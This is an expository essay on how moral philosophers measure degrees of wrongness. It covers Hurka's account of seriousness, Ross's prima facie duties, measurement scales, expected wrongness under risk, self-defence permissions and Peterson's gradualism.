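# Measuring how far an action departs from what ethics requires

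## Requirements, options and scales

Most ethical theories judge actions right or wrong, but in everyday life people also judge some wrong actions to be worse than others. In *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, Hurka (2019) gives the example that murder is more seriously wrong than stealing a car, which is more seriously wrong than breaking a promise to have lunch. People expect more guilt, more blame and heavier punishment for the more serious wrong. A measure of wrongness makes such judgements systematic by ranking wrong actions or giving each a number. Philosophers have proposed several measures, and engineers have written others for artificial agents that must follow moral or legal rules.

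In a case that Hurka uses, someone ought, all things considered, to save ten people from drowning, but saves only six so as not to miss the start of a television programme. Suppose also that the agent could save nobody, that the rescue is safe, that nobody else will come, and that nothing else of moral weight depends on the choice. Saving six and saving none are both wrong, although four people die in the first case and ten in the second.

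### Options, verdicts and values

An agent's *option set* is the set of actions open to the agent at the time of choice. Here the options are to save ten people, six or none. The verdict on an action depends on the whole set. If the only boat had held six people, saving ten would not have been an option, and saving six would have been right. An onlooker who knew only that six people were brought ashore could not tell whether the agent could have saved ten.

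A *deontic verdict* is a judgement that an action is required, permitted or forbidden. In *Ethics in the Gray Area*, Peterson makes the usual distinction between deontic concepts, which are about what to do, and evaluative concepts such as good and bad, which are about the worth of things. He also follows the common convention that the right actions are exactly the permissible ones, that the wrong actions are exactly the impermissible ones, and that an action is obligatory when it is the only right option. Saving ten is therefore obligatory in the rescue. If there had been two groups of ten and time to reach only one, saving either group would have been right, so neither rescue would have been obligatory.

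Tappolet, in *The normativity of evaluative concepts*, points out that the deontic words "obligatory", "permissible" and "forbidden" can be defined in terms of one another. The forbidden is what is not permissible, and the obligatory is what it is forbidden not to do. "Obligatory" cannot be defined so simply in terms of the evaluative word "good". The view that people must always do whatever has the best consequences is a substantive moral theory, which others reject, rather than a definition. Evaluative words also apply to almost anything, including novels, knives and characters, whereas deontic words mostly concern agents and what they do.

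For measurement, the most important difference is whether a concept comes in degrees. One novel can be better than another, and one action can be more courageous than another. But Tappolet, following Hume, notes that people do not ordinarily call one action more obligatory than another. Her explanation is that a person either acts or does not, and that someone deciding what to do wants to know whether to act. She also considers the objection that an agent who must either kill or lie ought to lie, which seems to make killing more forbidden than lying. She replies that the prohibition on killing has priority over the prohibition on lying, but that priority does not imply degree.

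That reply is plausible up to a point. Knowing which of two duties gives way doesn't tell us by how much one outweighs the other. But not everyone accepts that deontic words lack degrees. Sinhababu (2018), in *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, holds that rightness and wrongness themselves vary on a continuous scale. Alastair Norcross prefers to compare actions as better or worse, and Kagan (2025), in *Is Norcross Right about Right?*, reads most of Norcross's book as rejecting claims about rightness altogether. Hurka avoids the dispute by conceding that nothing is *more wrong* than anything else and asking how *seriously* wrong an action is, meaning how grave it is given that it is wrong.

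### Two accounts of what makes an option right

*Maximising consequentialism* judges whether an action is right or wrong by ranking the agent's options by value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), the British philosophers Hastings Rashdall and G. E. Moore held that an action is right when it produces at least as much surplus good as any other action the agent could have performed. Their version, ideal utilitarianism, allows several kinds of good besides pleasure. Whatever the goods are, the procedure is to value the outcome of each option, find the highest value, and count every option below it as wrong. If each life saved counts for one unit, the rescue gives values of 10, 6 and 0, and only the first option is right. These theories lend themselves easily to measurement because the values contain more information than the verdict.

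W. D. Ross thought that this left out most of what people recognise as duty. *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (Ross 1930) proposes a plurality of *prima facie* duties. A prima facie duty is a feature of an action, such as keeping a promise, that would make the action an actual duty if it had no other morally significant features. Ross's list includes keeping promises, repairing wrongs one has done, returning services, doing good and not injuring others. Most actions fall under several of these headings. An action that breaks a promise in order to relieve someone's distress tends to be wrong because it breaks the promise and right because it relieves the distress. The agent's actual duty is the available option with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness.

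In the plain rescue the two accounts agree, because doing good is the only relevant consideration. They disagree when a promise is involved. Ross imagines that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, with everything else equal. A maximiser must break the promise, but Ross thought that only a much greater disparity could justify breaking it. His units are a simplification, since he assumed that good comes in definite amounts but denied that anyone could measure them exactly.

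*Duty strength* is the weight a prima facie duty has when it conflicts with others. Ross took the duty not to injure people to be more stringent than the duty to benefit them, but he gave no general rules for estimating stringency in particular cases. David McNaughton disputed even this rough ranking, arguing that no reading of "more binding" is both coherent and consistent with the rest of Ross's theory. *Are Some Prima Facie Duties More Binding than Others?* (2010) defends a reading meant to be both.

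Hurka argues that a theory like Ross's needs more than a ranking. When an agent is unsure whether an action will fulfil a duty, one must be able to multiply the duty's strength by a probability. When several duties favour the same action, one must be able to add their strengths. He also shows how a number might be found. Suppose that killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least twenty others. Then the duty not to kill is as strong as the duty to save twenty, since at that point the two cancel out. To call it twenty times as strong as the duty to save one person, one must also assume that the strength of the duty to save lives grows in proportion to the number of lives.

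### What the numbers mean

What one can infer from a number depends on the kind of scale it comes from. For example, an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary (*Measurement in Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The standard classification comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who sorted scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) by the changes one can make to all their values without losing information. If a statement is true before such a change but false after it, it reflects the choice of numerals, not a fact about the things measured.

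The nominal scale, the least demanding of his types, only sorts things into classes, as numbers on football shirts do. Without any further comparison, the labels "right" and "wrong" form a nominal scale. Measuring how wrong an action is requires one of the three stronger types.

**Ordinal scales** give only order. The hardness scale for minerals is a standard example. Any change that preserves the order is allowed, so 1, 2, 3 could become 1, 2, 500. An ordinal scale is enough to express "Murder is more seriously wrong than breaking a promise."

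**Interval scales**, such as calendar dates and Celsius temperatures, also make differences comparable. Multiplying every value by a positive constant and adding another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, preserves these comparisons. Hurka needs at least an interval scale for his claim that, where the only duty is to do good, the difference between saving twenty people and saving nineteen equals the difference between saving three and saving two.

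**Ratio scales**, such as those for length and weight, have a true zero. The only change they allow is multiplication by a positive constant, as in converting feet to inches. Hurka's suggestion that the duty not to murder is more than ten times stronger than the duty not to break a promise needs a ratio scale, since "ten times" has no meaning without a true zero.

If the values 10, 6 and 0 in the rescue example are merely ordinal, one could replace them with 10, 1 and 0, which keep the options in the same order. Saving six would then fall nine units short of the best option instead of four, and would look almost as bad as saving nobody. Ordinal values therefore can't measure how far an option falls short.

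Suppose instead that the values form an interval scale. An option's *shortfall* is the value of the best available option minus its own, so saving six has a shortfall of 4 and saving none has a shortfall of 10. Doubling the values and adding 100 gives 120, 112 and 100, and the shortfalls become 8 and 20. The larger is still two and a half times the smaller. The added constant drops out when one value is subtracted from another, so an interval scale for the value of outcomes is enough to give a ratio scale for shortfalls. Stevens gives the parallel of time, where it makes no sense to call one date twice another, but one period can be twice as long as another.

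Counting people is measurement on a ratio scale, which can make the figures in rescue cases look better founded than they are. The number of lives is beyond dispute, but it is a moral assumption that each life adds the same amount of value, or that the seriousness of the wrong increases in proportion to the number.

### A shortfall is not a distance

It is natural to speak of how far an action is from what morality requires. In mathematics, however, "distance" has a strict meaning. A function *d* that gives a non-negative number for any two things *x*, *y* in a set is a distance, or metric, if it meets three conditions for all *x*, *y* and *z* in the set:

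- *d*(*x*, *y*) = 0 if *x* and *y* are the same thing, and only then;
- *d*(*x*, *y*) = *d*(*y*, *x*), which is symmetry;
- *d*(*x*, *z*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) + *d*(*y*, *z*), the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

Most measures of wrongness fail at least one of these conditions. One example is the amount by which option *x* is worse than option *y*, *s*(*x*, *y*) = max(0, *v*(*y*) − *v*(*x*)), where *v* is the value of an option. If value is the number of people saved, saving six is worse than saving ten by 4, but saving ten is worse than saving six by 0, so symmetry fails. The zero condition also fails, because that 0 is between two different actions. It fails even when the options have equal value. If the agent could save either of two separate groups of six, *s* would be zero in both directions.

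The triangle inequality does hold. Going from none to ten gives 10, which equals the 6 from none to six plus the 4 from six to ten. It would fail if the measure squared the number of lives lost to weigh large failures more heavily. The direct step would then give 100, while the two smaller steps would add up to only 36 + 16 = 52.

A measure of wrongness has to be one-sided, because doing more than morality demands is not a failure. Ignoring the sign of the difference in value would restore symmetry but make the measure useless for this purpose. Someone who had to save six people and saved ten would be four units away from the requirement, exactly as far as someone who had to save ten and saved six. "Distance" is therefore a metaphor for most of these measures, and two actions with equal shortfalls need not resemble each other in any way.

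### Within one choice and between choices

"Saving none is more seriously wrong than saving six" compares two actions in the same option set. Hurka calls this a *within-choice* comparison. A *between-choice* comparison concerns actions from different option sets, which different people may face at different times. An example is the claim that committing murder in one situation is more seriously wrong than breaking a promise in another.

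Ranking the options within each choice is not enough to compare wrongs across choices. Suppose one agent takes the second-best of three options, saving six people when ten could have been saved. Another agent, in a different situation, takes the worse of two options, saving nobody when three could have been saved. These rankings don't determine which agent did the graver wrong. The first agent's wrong is more serious if we measure by shortfall, which is four lives rather than three, but the first agent did far better if we measure by the number of people saved. Either answer requires a scale that covers both situations and a reason for choosing that scale over the other.

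The distinction also affects right actions. Hurka reports Peter Graham's argument that rightness does not come in degrees. On this argument, a choice often has only one right option, so there is no other right option to compare it with, and where it has several, the agent's duties support none of them less than the others. Hurka agrees about options within a single choice but holds that right actions in different choices can differ in degree. Saving ten lives in one situation can be, in his phrase, "more importantly right" than keeping a minor promise in another, because it fulfils a stronger duty.

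### Where the measuring starts

Any measure of failure also needs a point to measure from. In the original rescue the obvious candidates coincide, since the best option is also the least that the agent may do. A small change separates them. Suppose that the agent can also stop at eight, and that reaching the last two people would mean risking the agent's own life, so that saving eight is permissible. Suppose too that the local lifeboat service has a standing order to bring in at least five people before returning to shore. One can then measure each action from the best option, from the line of permissibility or from the stated rule, using the number of people by which it falls short:

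| Action | Short of the best option | Short of the line of permissibility | Short of the stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save ten | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Save eight | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Save six | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Save none | 10 | 8 | 5 |

Saving eight people is not wrong at all, even though the best option would save two more. Saving six is wrong, although the standing order requires saving only five.

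## Why a right-or-wrong verdict is not enough for choosing

An agent who knows all the relevant facts and is willing to do the right thing only needs to know which options are right. But some agents have already ruled out the right option, and others can't tell which option it is. People also have to decide how much guilt, blame or punishment a past wrong calls for. Philosophers have argued that in all three cases people need some measure of how wrong an action is, as well as a verdict on whether it is wrong.

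### Choosing among wrong actions

Suppose the rescuer in the drowning case is determined not to miss the start of the television programme. Saving all ten people is still possible, but the rescuer will not do it. The other two options, saving six and saving none, are both wrong, so the verdict alone gives no reason to prefer either. Yet the rescuer plainly ought to save six rather than none. If so, wrong actions have a moral ranking that the verdict leaves out.

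Philosophers call a duty that applies to someone who is breaking another duty a *contrary-to-duty obligation*. A well-known example is the "gentle murder" that James Forrester described in 1984. Nobody ought to commit murder, but a person who does ought to do it gently. Both statements seem true, yet together they produce a paradox in the standard logic of obligation, in which anyone who ought to do something also ought to do whatever that logically entails. If a man is in fact going to murder his neighbour, it seems to follow that he ought to murder him gently. Murdering him gently entails murdering him, so it also follows that he ought to murder his neighbour.

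One common remedy is to rank possible situations from better to worse. The duty to be gentle then means only that, among situations with a murder, the best are those in which the murderer is gentle. It doesn't imply that the best situations overall include a murder. An ordinal ranking, with no murder first, a gentle murder second and a brutal one third, is enough to show which wrong to prefer, so the situations don't need numerical scores.

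The argument depends on the right option still being open, since saving six would be right if the only boat held no more. On both the maximising account and Ross's, the best available option is right, so an agent with a finite number of options always has a right one. The possible exceptions are tragic dilemmas. In the story of Agamemnon, for example, his duty as a father not to kill his daughter is matched by an equally strong duty as a commander to let the Greek fleet sail. Hurka notes in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* that some philosophers deny that such conflicts are possible. Outside such dilemmas, a ranking of wrong actions is advice for people who are going to reject the advice to do what is right, but in the rescue, following it would still save six lives.

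Some of the Stoics would have denied it any moral basis. Hurka cites the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius, who reports that they thought all moral mistakes equal because people who make large mistakes and people who make small ones are "equally not acting correctly". A modern version of the thesis is that a wrong action is one that is not permitted, and that every action is either permitted or not.

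Hurka replies that wrong actions can still differ in seriousness, and compares being wrong to being more than six feet tall. A man of six feet one inch and a man of six feet ten in one sense meet that description equally. But height comes in degrees, so we can also say that the second man is *far* more than six feet tall. In the same way, an action can be far over the line between right and wrong if the features that make it wrong come in degrees. The comparison shows that the idea of a more serious wrong is coherent, but not that every wrong depends on features that come in degrees. Someone who believed in absolute rules, with no underlying reasons to weigh, could still agree with the Stoics.

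### Choosing under risk

In a case the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991, a doctor named Jill has to treat John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. One drug will relieve the complaint without fully curing it. Of two other drugs, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't find out which is which. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, traces this type of case to a note in a 1980 book by Donald Regan.

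Discussions of the case usually separate what is *objectively* right, given the facts, from what is *subjectively* right, given the agent's beliefs or evidence. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Jill should prescribe the safe drug.
2. The safe drug is certain to be objectively wrong, because one of the other drugs would have cured John completely.
3. Each of the other drugs has an even chance of being objectively right.
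4. If Jill had only these verdicts and their probabilities to go on, she would have reason to gamble with John's life.
5. She therefore needs to know more about her options than whether each is right or wrong.

The first premise is the one in dispute. Mason reports that Fred Feldman discussed a case with the same structure and insisted that the agent ought to do whatever would in fact turn out best. She rejects that view and holds that the right action is, roughly, the one it would be rational to choose given the limits of what the agent can know. But she concedes that the example alone is not an argument against someone like Feldman, who can accept its consequence. Feldman has since added an account of subjective rightness to his theory, so he too offers Jill something besides the objective verdict.

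Peter Graham offered a different answer in 2010. He defends *objectivism*, the view that an agent's obligations depend on the facts and not on the agent's beliefs or evidence. He therefore agrees that prescribing the safe drug is wrong. But as Smith (2022), in *Moral Decision Guides*, explains, he adds that wrongs can be more or less serious, and that a morally conscientious doctor would commit the minor wrong rather than risk the major one. The natural way to make this precise is to minimise *expected wrongness*. For each possible state of the world, one multiplies the degree of wrongness that the option would have in that state by the probability of the state, and then adds up the results:

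EW(*a*) = *p*₁*W*(*a*, *s*₁) + *p*₂*W*(*a*, *s*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*W*(*a*, *s*ₙ)

Here *W*(*a*, *s*) is how wrong option *a* would be in state *s*, and *p* is the probability of that state. Regan's case, as Gustafsson (2016), in *Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better*, sets it out, has two equally likely states and describes the wrongs only as "very minor" and "major". If a very minor wrong counts as 1, a major one as 100 and a right action as 0, Jill's choice looks like this:

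| Option | Wrongness in state 1 | Wrongness in state 2 | Expected wrongness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drug | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drug B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Drug C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The safe drug has by far the lowest expected wrongness, although it is the only option with no chance of being right.

Suppose instead that John's illness is much worse, and the safe drug helps so little that prescribing it would be a wrong of 90. Its expected wrongness is now 90, against 50 for each of the others, so Jill should gamble. With these figures, the choice switches when the certain wrong passes 50. Gustafsson agrees that a conscientious person would switch if the certain wrong were almost as serious as the major one. Yet in each state, the safe drug still ranks below the drug that cures and above the drug that kills. A rule based only on this order and the probabilities would therefore produce the same choice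 in both versions. Explaining why the choice changes requires a cardinal scale, which measures how far apart the wrongs are.

An interval scale is enough for this purpose. Doubling every degree of wrongness and adding 100 gives the safe drug 102 in the first version and 280 in the second, while the other two drugs have 200 in both. The advice stays the same, so the argument doesn't depend on where the zero is.

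Graham's answer leaves unclear in what sense Jill *ought* to prescribe the safe drug if prescribing it is wrong. Graham first said that this is a pragmatic "ought", which concerns the best means to an agent's goals. Even the devil could use it when deciding whether a plague would cause more suffering than an earthquake. Smith objects that Jill ought to prescribe the safe drug whether or not acting morally is one of her goals. Graham later said that Jill ought to do what would be rational for someone with the goals of a morally conscientious person. Smith replies that choosing those goals, and not those of an ideal investor or athlete, makes this a moral "ought". Smith's reply seems right, but it affects whether Graham's rule is a moral one more than it affects the need for degrees of wrongness.

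Olsen (2015), in *Variations on Some Rossian Themes*, avoids the puzzle by treating the rule as an account of subjective rightness. He proposes that an action is subjectively right if no alternative has lower expected wrongness given the agent's evidence. He admits that people will find the calculations extremely difficult in realistic situations. He replies that he is trying to explain what makes an action subjectively right, and that finding an easy procedure for making decisions is a separate project.

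A measure of wrongness can't make up for missing probabilities, so it leaves some agents without help. Mason recounts a case of Smith's in which a doctor, Harry, must choose among three treatments without knowing the odds. Each might cure the patient, but at worst the patient would lose a foot with the first, the left hand with the second, and the right hand with the third, each loss worse than the one before. A colleague who knows the odds tells Harry only that the first treatment is not the best prospect. Harry might sensibly choose it anyway, because its worst outcome is the mildest. This is Jackson's problem again, except that a calculation of prospects now rules out the option known not to be best.

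### Does the value of outcomes already do the work?

Jill could also have decided without measuring wrongness. Smith takes the outcome values from Michael Zimmerman and includes the option of not treating John, which would leave his condition permanently incurable. The last column of the table shows each option's average shortfall over the two states.

| Option | Value in state 1 | Value in state 2 | Expected value | Expected shortfall |
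|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drug | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Drug that cures in state 1 | 50 | −100 | −25 | 75 |
| Drug that cures in state 2 | −100 | 50 | −25 | 75 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Ranking the options from highest to lowest expected value gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest expected shortfall. A later section proves that the two rules always agree if wrongness is shortfall. A maximiser who can already calculate expected value therefore gets no further guidance from calculating expected wrongness.

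Olsen prefers a rule about expected wrongness because people hold different moral theories. Someone might have good reason to be a Kantian and to believe that an action is right only if everyone could act on its principle. They might also have overwhelming evidence that one option passes this test, while another scores better on Ross's balance of duties. Telling the Kantian to maximise the expected balance of Ross's duties seems mistaken, just as telling Ross to maximise expected happiness would be. A rule about expected wrongness lets each theory determine what makes actions wrong. But it also requires each theory to provide degrees of wrongness, and it isn't obvious how a pass-or-fail Kantian test would do so. Someone who is unsure which theory is true also needs a scale common to all of them.

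Chappell (2021), in *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?*, agrees with Graham that a conscientious person cares about something objective that comes in degrees, but thinks this is how *preferable* an option is, not how wrong. He argues that what an agent must do depends partly on what the agent can do, so an agent can avoid wrongdoing by becoming incapable of much. In the rescue case, suppose that the agent will face the choice tomorrow and will probably save six people when ten could have been saved. The agent then learns that the boat may break down through no fault of their own. Without the boat, the agent would save nobody and do nothing wrong. If a conscientious person aimed to avoid wrongdoing, the possible breakdown would be good news.

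A reader of Chappell's blog objected that making oneself incompetent would itself be wrong, so Graham's view already condemns it. Chappell replied with a case in which, as with the boat, the options disappear through no fault of the agent's. His reply is convincing for future choices, where the options can change. It is less convincing within a single choice, where the options are fixed and an agent can't make an action less wrong by removing the alternatives. Preferability also doesn't have to mean the value of outcomes. On Ross's view, for example, it would have to mean the strength of the duties for and against an option. Chappell's argument is therefore a reason to choose a different graded notion rather than to go back to verdicts without degrees.

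### Permissions

Graham's rule has a more serious problem when morality permits an action without requiring it. Wedgwood (2023), in *Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics*, retells an example by Seth Lazar. Alice can survive a lethal attack only by killing Bill and using his body as a shield. She is almost certain that Bill, a business competitor, ordered the attack. Killing him would not violate his rights if he did, but it would be a grave wrong if he didn't. Alice has no dependants or outstanding obligations, so letting herself die would not be wrong in either case.

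Suppose that Alice is 99 per cent sure of Bill's guilt and that killing an innocent man has a wrongness of 1,000. The expected wrongness of killing Bill is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and the expected wrongness of letting herself die is 0. The rule therefore requires Alice to let herself die. Better evidence would help her only if it made her certain, since any chance that Bill is innocent keeps the expected wrongness of killing him above zero. Real attacks always involve some doubt about the facts, so the rule would forbid all self-defence. Wedgwood and Lazar reject this as an extreme view, and most people who are not radical pacifists would agree.

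A scale of wrongness leaves out Alice's own life, because losing it would not be a wrong that she commits. So nothing on the scale can offset even a tiny risk of wronging Bill.

The same thing happens with *supererogatory* actions, which go beyond what duty requires. Olsen imagines a child trapped in a burning house. Anyone who goes in will suffer burns that leave them permanently disabled, so it is permissible to stay outside. Someone who does go in, however, would be wrong to rescue a bed instead of the child, since rescuing the child would injure them no further. Suppose the agent's evidence makes it equally likely that he will rescue the child or the bed. If rescuing the bed is a wrong of 20, going in has an expected wrongness of 10 and staying outside has 0. The rule therefore forbids him to go in.

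Olsen is not sure that this result is mistaken, but he suggests a repair. He gives supererogatory actions negative degrees of wrongness. If rescuing the child counts as −50, going in has an expected wrongness of (−50 + 20) ÷ 2 = −15. That makes going in permissible, but staying outside no longer has the lowest score. He therefore adds that any option with an expected wrongness of zero or less is also permissible, which allows both options. Unlike the original rule, the repaired one needs a true zero.

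This repair doesn't help in Alice's case, though. Killing a guilty attacker is permissible but not supererogatory, so killing Bill still has a wrongness of 0 if he is guilty and 1,000 if he is innocent. Its expected wrongness is still 10, which is above zero and above the expected wrongness of letting herself die.

*Deontological Decision Theory and Agent-Centered Options* (Lazar 2017) concludes that permissions to favour or sacrifice one's own interests require a change in the decision rule, not just in the values that go into it. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar follows ordinary decision theory in comparing how strongly reasons support an action in each state and weighting that support by the state's probability, but he drops the requirement to choose whichever action comes out highest. In one of his examples, the owner of the last ticket for a play may keep it even though somebody else would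 enjoy the play somewhat more. Replacing wrongness with the value of outcomes would not allow for that permission either if the rule were still to maximise.

In *Deontological Decision Theory and the Grounds of Subjective Permissibility*, Lazar (2019) calls minimising expected wrongness a "verdicts" approach because it starts from judgements about what would be permissible in each state. The alternative is to start from the underlying reasons, so that Alice's interest in staying alive can count against the small risk that Bill is innocent. This approach gives up Graham's rule but still needs cardinal degrees, because one must say how strong the reasons are before multiplying their strengths by probabilities.

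Lazar and Graham (2019) extend the difficulty in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*. They argue that when an ordinarily wrong action becomes permissible because it prevents something worse, it is often *merely* permissible, so the agent may also refuse to do it. Refusing would then have an expected wrongness of zero. If there was any doubt that the evil was the lesser one, acting would have an expected wrongness above zero, and Graham's original rule would forbid it.

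### Guilt, blame and punishment

Degrees of wrongness also matter after the choice, because people think more serious wrongs call for more guilt, blame and punishment. Hurka adds that greater guilt can be more intense or last longer, and that the claim about punishment depends on the *retributivist* view, which holds that punishment should give wrongdoers what they deserve. A murderer who felt only as guilty as someone who had missed a lunch appointment would not be responding properly to the murder. If fitting responses vary in strength even when the agents are otherwise alike, the wrongs themselves must differ in some way.

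The argument also suggests that someone who can't decide which of two actions was more seriously wrong can ask which calls for more guilt, blame or punishment. But other things are rarely equal. In particular, people often commit the more serious wrongs from worse motives. On some views, an action's wrongness doesn't depend on its motive, and a bad motive calls for shame rather than guilt. In practice the two feelings mix, so it is hard to tell how much of a murderer's remorse is a response to the killing and how much to the hatred behind it. Motive can also affect blame. A person who kills out of sadistic hatred may be more blameworthy than one who kills out of excessive anger at an injustice, even if the two killings are equally wrong.

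A person with an excuse can act wrongly without being blameworthy. Suppose that Alice had excellent evidence against Bill, killed him, and later learned that he was innocent. Wedgwood finds it plausible that she violated his rights but is not blameworthy, because her evidence excuses her. If we measured the wrong by how much blame she deserves, killing an innocent man would look trivial. The same measure can also make a right act look wrong. If Jill gambles on one of the dangerous drugs and happens to cure John, she does what is objectively right but still deserves blame for her recklessness. Duress and culpable ignorance also affect blame in ways that don't depend simply on how serious the wrong was.

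To isolate how serious a wrong is, we can compare wrongs by people who had the same motives, knew the same things and were under the same pressure. But Lazar holds that for some duties the agent's evidence affects how serious the wrong is, as well as how far the agent is to blame. He thinks a soldier's killing of an innocent person is objectively worse the more likely it was, when the soldier acted, that the victim was innocent, because taking the greater risk shows the victim less respect. If he is right, holding the evidence fixed removes part of what the comparison is supposed to measure.

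## What it means for wrongness to come in degrees

To say that wrongness comes in degrees can mean at least three things. Hurka holds that every action is either right or wrong, but that some wrong actions are more seriously wrong than others. Peterson holds that a single action can be partly right and partly wrong. Norcross thinks consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, should rank actions as better or worse without calling them right or wrong. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the other two, and each calls for a different kind of measure.

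### Wrong actions that are more serious than others

In *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, Hurka compares being wrong to being more than six feet tall. Only someone over six feet can be far over, and on this comparison only a wrong action can have a degree of seriousness. An action that isn't wrong has none, even if something counts against it. For example, someone who rightly breaks a promise to save a life hasn't committed even a minor wrong.

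The comparison also needs wrong-making features that come in degrees. Ross's duties qualify, since they vary in strength. Kant's best-known test does not, at least on a straightforward reading. An action fails the test if a world in which everyone acted on the agent's principle would contradict itself, and a world can't be slightly self-contradictory. Hurka points out that a lying promise to have lunch would then be just as wrong as murder. Kant's rule against treating people *merely* as means doesn't allow for degrees either, because someone who is treated even slightly as an end is not treated merely as a means. Sinhababu suggests changing the rule so that an action is wrong to the extent that it treats others as means. That would allow for degrees, but it is a large change to Kant's theory, since a manipulator who made a few concessions to the victim would then violate the rule.

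On Hurka's view, right actions can also differ in importance, but he concedes to Graham that they do so only when they belong to different choices. The importance of a right action can therefore never help anyone choose. If the notion is useful, it is as a ground for pride, praise or reward when people later judge actions from different choices.

A sceptic can deny even that. The philosopher A. C. Ewing observed that there are many obligatory actions we would not admire people for performing, though we would blame them for failing to. When we do praise a right action, we may be praising the motive, the resistance to temptation, or the willingness to go beyond duty. Hurka agrees about duties such as not killing and not lying, since we don't give political leaders credit for not murdering anyone. But he thinks doing a great deal of good is different. His example is Jean Chrétien, the Canadian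 prime minister who kept his country out of the Iraq War and has often said he is proud of it. Hurka assumes that the decision was right. It did not hurt Chrétien politically, and he did not describe it as hard to reach, so his pride seems to be a response to the harm he prevented. Even so, someone who saves a hundred people by pressing a button may have no ground for pride, because pride may also require some effort.

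If Hurka is right about such cases, the importance of a right action must also be calculated differently from the seriousness of a wrong one. Suppose an agent can save either ten people in one lake or six in another, and rightly saves the ten. If we subtracted the rejected option, this rescue would count for only four lives, though it would have counted for ten without the second lake. Hurka thinks that having a less good option doesn't affect how much praise the agent deserves. He concludes that the importance of such an action depends on how much good it does compared with some baseline, such as what would have happened if nobody had been there to act. He admits that the baseline is hard to specify, especially when the right action is an omission like Chrétien's.

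### Actions that are partly right and partly wrong

Peterson accepts that murder is more wrong than speeding, but points out that both could still be simply wrong. His own view, the *gradualist hypothesis*, is that moral language contains, and should contain, concepts such as "somewhat right" and "almost entirely right", and that some actions fit them.

Gradualism is also different from the view that "wrong" is vague. In an example of vagueness that Peterson takes from the philosopher Tom Dougherty, making noise at a party is clearly not wrong at 8 pm, clearly wrong at 3 am, and neither clearly wrong nor clearly not wrong at midnight. A gradualist doesn't need a blurred boundary like this, and could hold, for instance, that an action is entirely right if none of the agent's obligations conflict, and partly right and partly wrong if any do.

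The idea comes from *multidimensional consequentialism*, a theory that Peterson set out in a book in 2013. It holds that the rightness of an action depends only on its consequences, but on several aspects of them that can't be reduced to one another, such as total wellbeing and equality. It also denies that there is always an exact rate of exchange between these aspects. Peterson illustrates the result with three actions:

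| Action | Total wellbeing | Equality | Degree of rightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Poor | 0.5 |
| B | Good, but not best | Good, but not best | 0.99 |
| C | Poor | Best | 0.5 |

Someone who cared only about total wellbeing would call A right and the others wrong, and someone who cared only about equality would say the same of C. On Peterson's view none of the three is entirely right, because each falls short in some respect, but B comes closest. He uses the degrees to illustrate what such a theory might imply, and doesn't derive them from the amounts of wellbeing and equality.

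His main argument for degrees concerns what he calls *deontic leaps*. Andrić and Tanyi (2015), in *Multi-dimensional consequentialism and degrees of rightness*, examine it through a choice between giving Alice 100 units of wellbeing and Bob 50, or giving them 60 each. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The first option is right as far as wellbeing is concerned and wrong as far as equality is concerned. The second option is the reverse.
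2. The final verdict on an option must reflect every moral aspect that bears on it.
3. A plain verdict of "right" or "wrong" on either option reflects one aspect and ignores the other.
4. Each option is therefore right to some degree and wrong to some degree.

Being right in one respect doesn't make an act simply right. Peterson contrasts ethics with football, where a team that loses by three goals to one gets nothing for its goal, and a win by four to one counts for no more than a win by three to one. In ethics, he says, every respect in which an act is right or wrong has to count in the final verdict.

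Andrić and Tanyi accept the first step and reject the second. They argue that a moral theory's full account of a case includes its judgements about each aspect as well as its overall verdict, so the theory can still account for equality even if the verdict doesn't reflect it. Nor does a property generally have to reflect what it is based on. A team wins because it scored three goals to one, for example, yet winning is all or nothing. Peterson could answer that if some outcomes can't be fully compared, the verdicts should reflect the gaps in their ranking. But a theory can handle such gaps without degrees by calling both options right when neither is more important than the other. The critics' case seems stronger, since the second step comes close to assuming the argument's conclusion.

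They add that verdicts are meant to guide action and help assign blame, and that partial verdicts serve both purposes badly. An agent who asks what to do and hears that nothing would be entirely right has not received much guidance. If people deserve blame for any wrong they commit without an excuse, an agent with no entirely right option could be blameworthy whatever he or she did. But treating the lack of such an option as an excuse would go too far, because it would excuse every partly wrong action open to the agent.

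Peterson has since addressed the problem of guidance by separating the moral status of an action from what a conscientious agent may rationally do. He lists five possible rules for actions that are partly right and partly wrong, without choosing among them. Such an action might be permissible whenever it is not entirely wrong, only if no alternative is more right, or only if it is not more wrong than right. There might be no fact about whether it is permissible. Or it might be permissible only if the agent picks it at random with a probability that reflects its degree of rightness.

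These rules give very different advice about the three actions in the table. Two of them allow all three actions, since A and C are exactly as right as they are wrong. The rule of choosing the most right action allows only B. If the random rule makes probabilities proportional to degrees, the agent does B about half the time and A and C about a quarter of the time each, so about half the time the agent does something half right when a nearly perfect option is available. Andrić and Tanyi report that Peterson favoured a random rule in his book, with probabilities that also depend on how much is at stake, because fixed choices between options that aren't fully comparable can lead to guaranteed losses. That is a reason to randomise between A and C, but a weak reason to pass over B. Choosing the most right action is more sensible, though it makes the advice all or nothing again.

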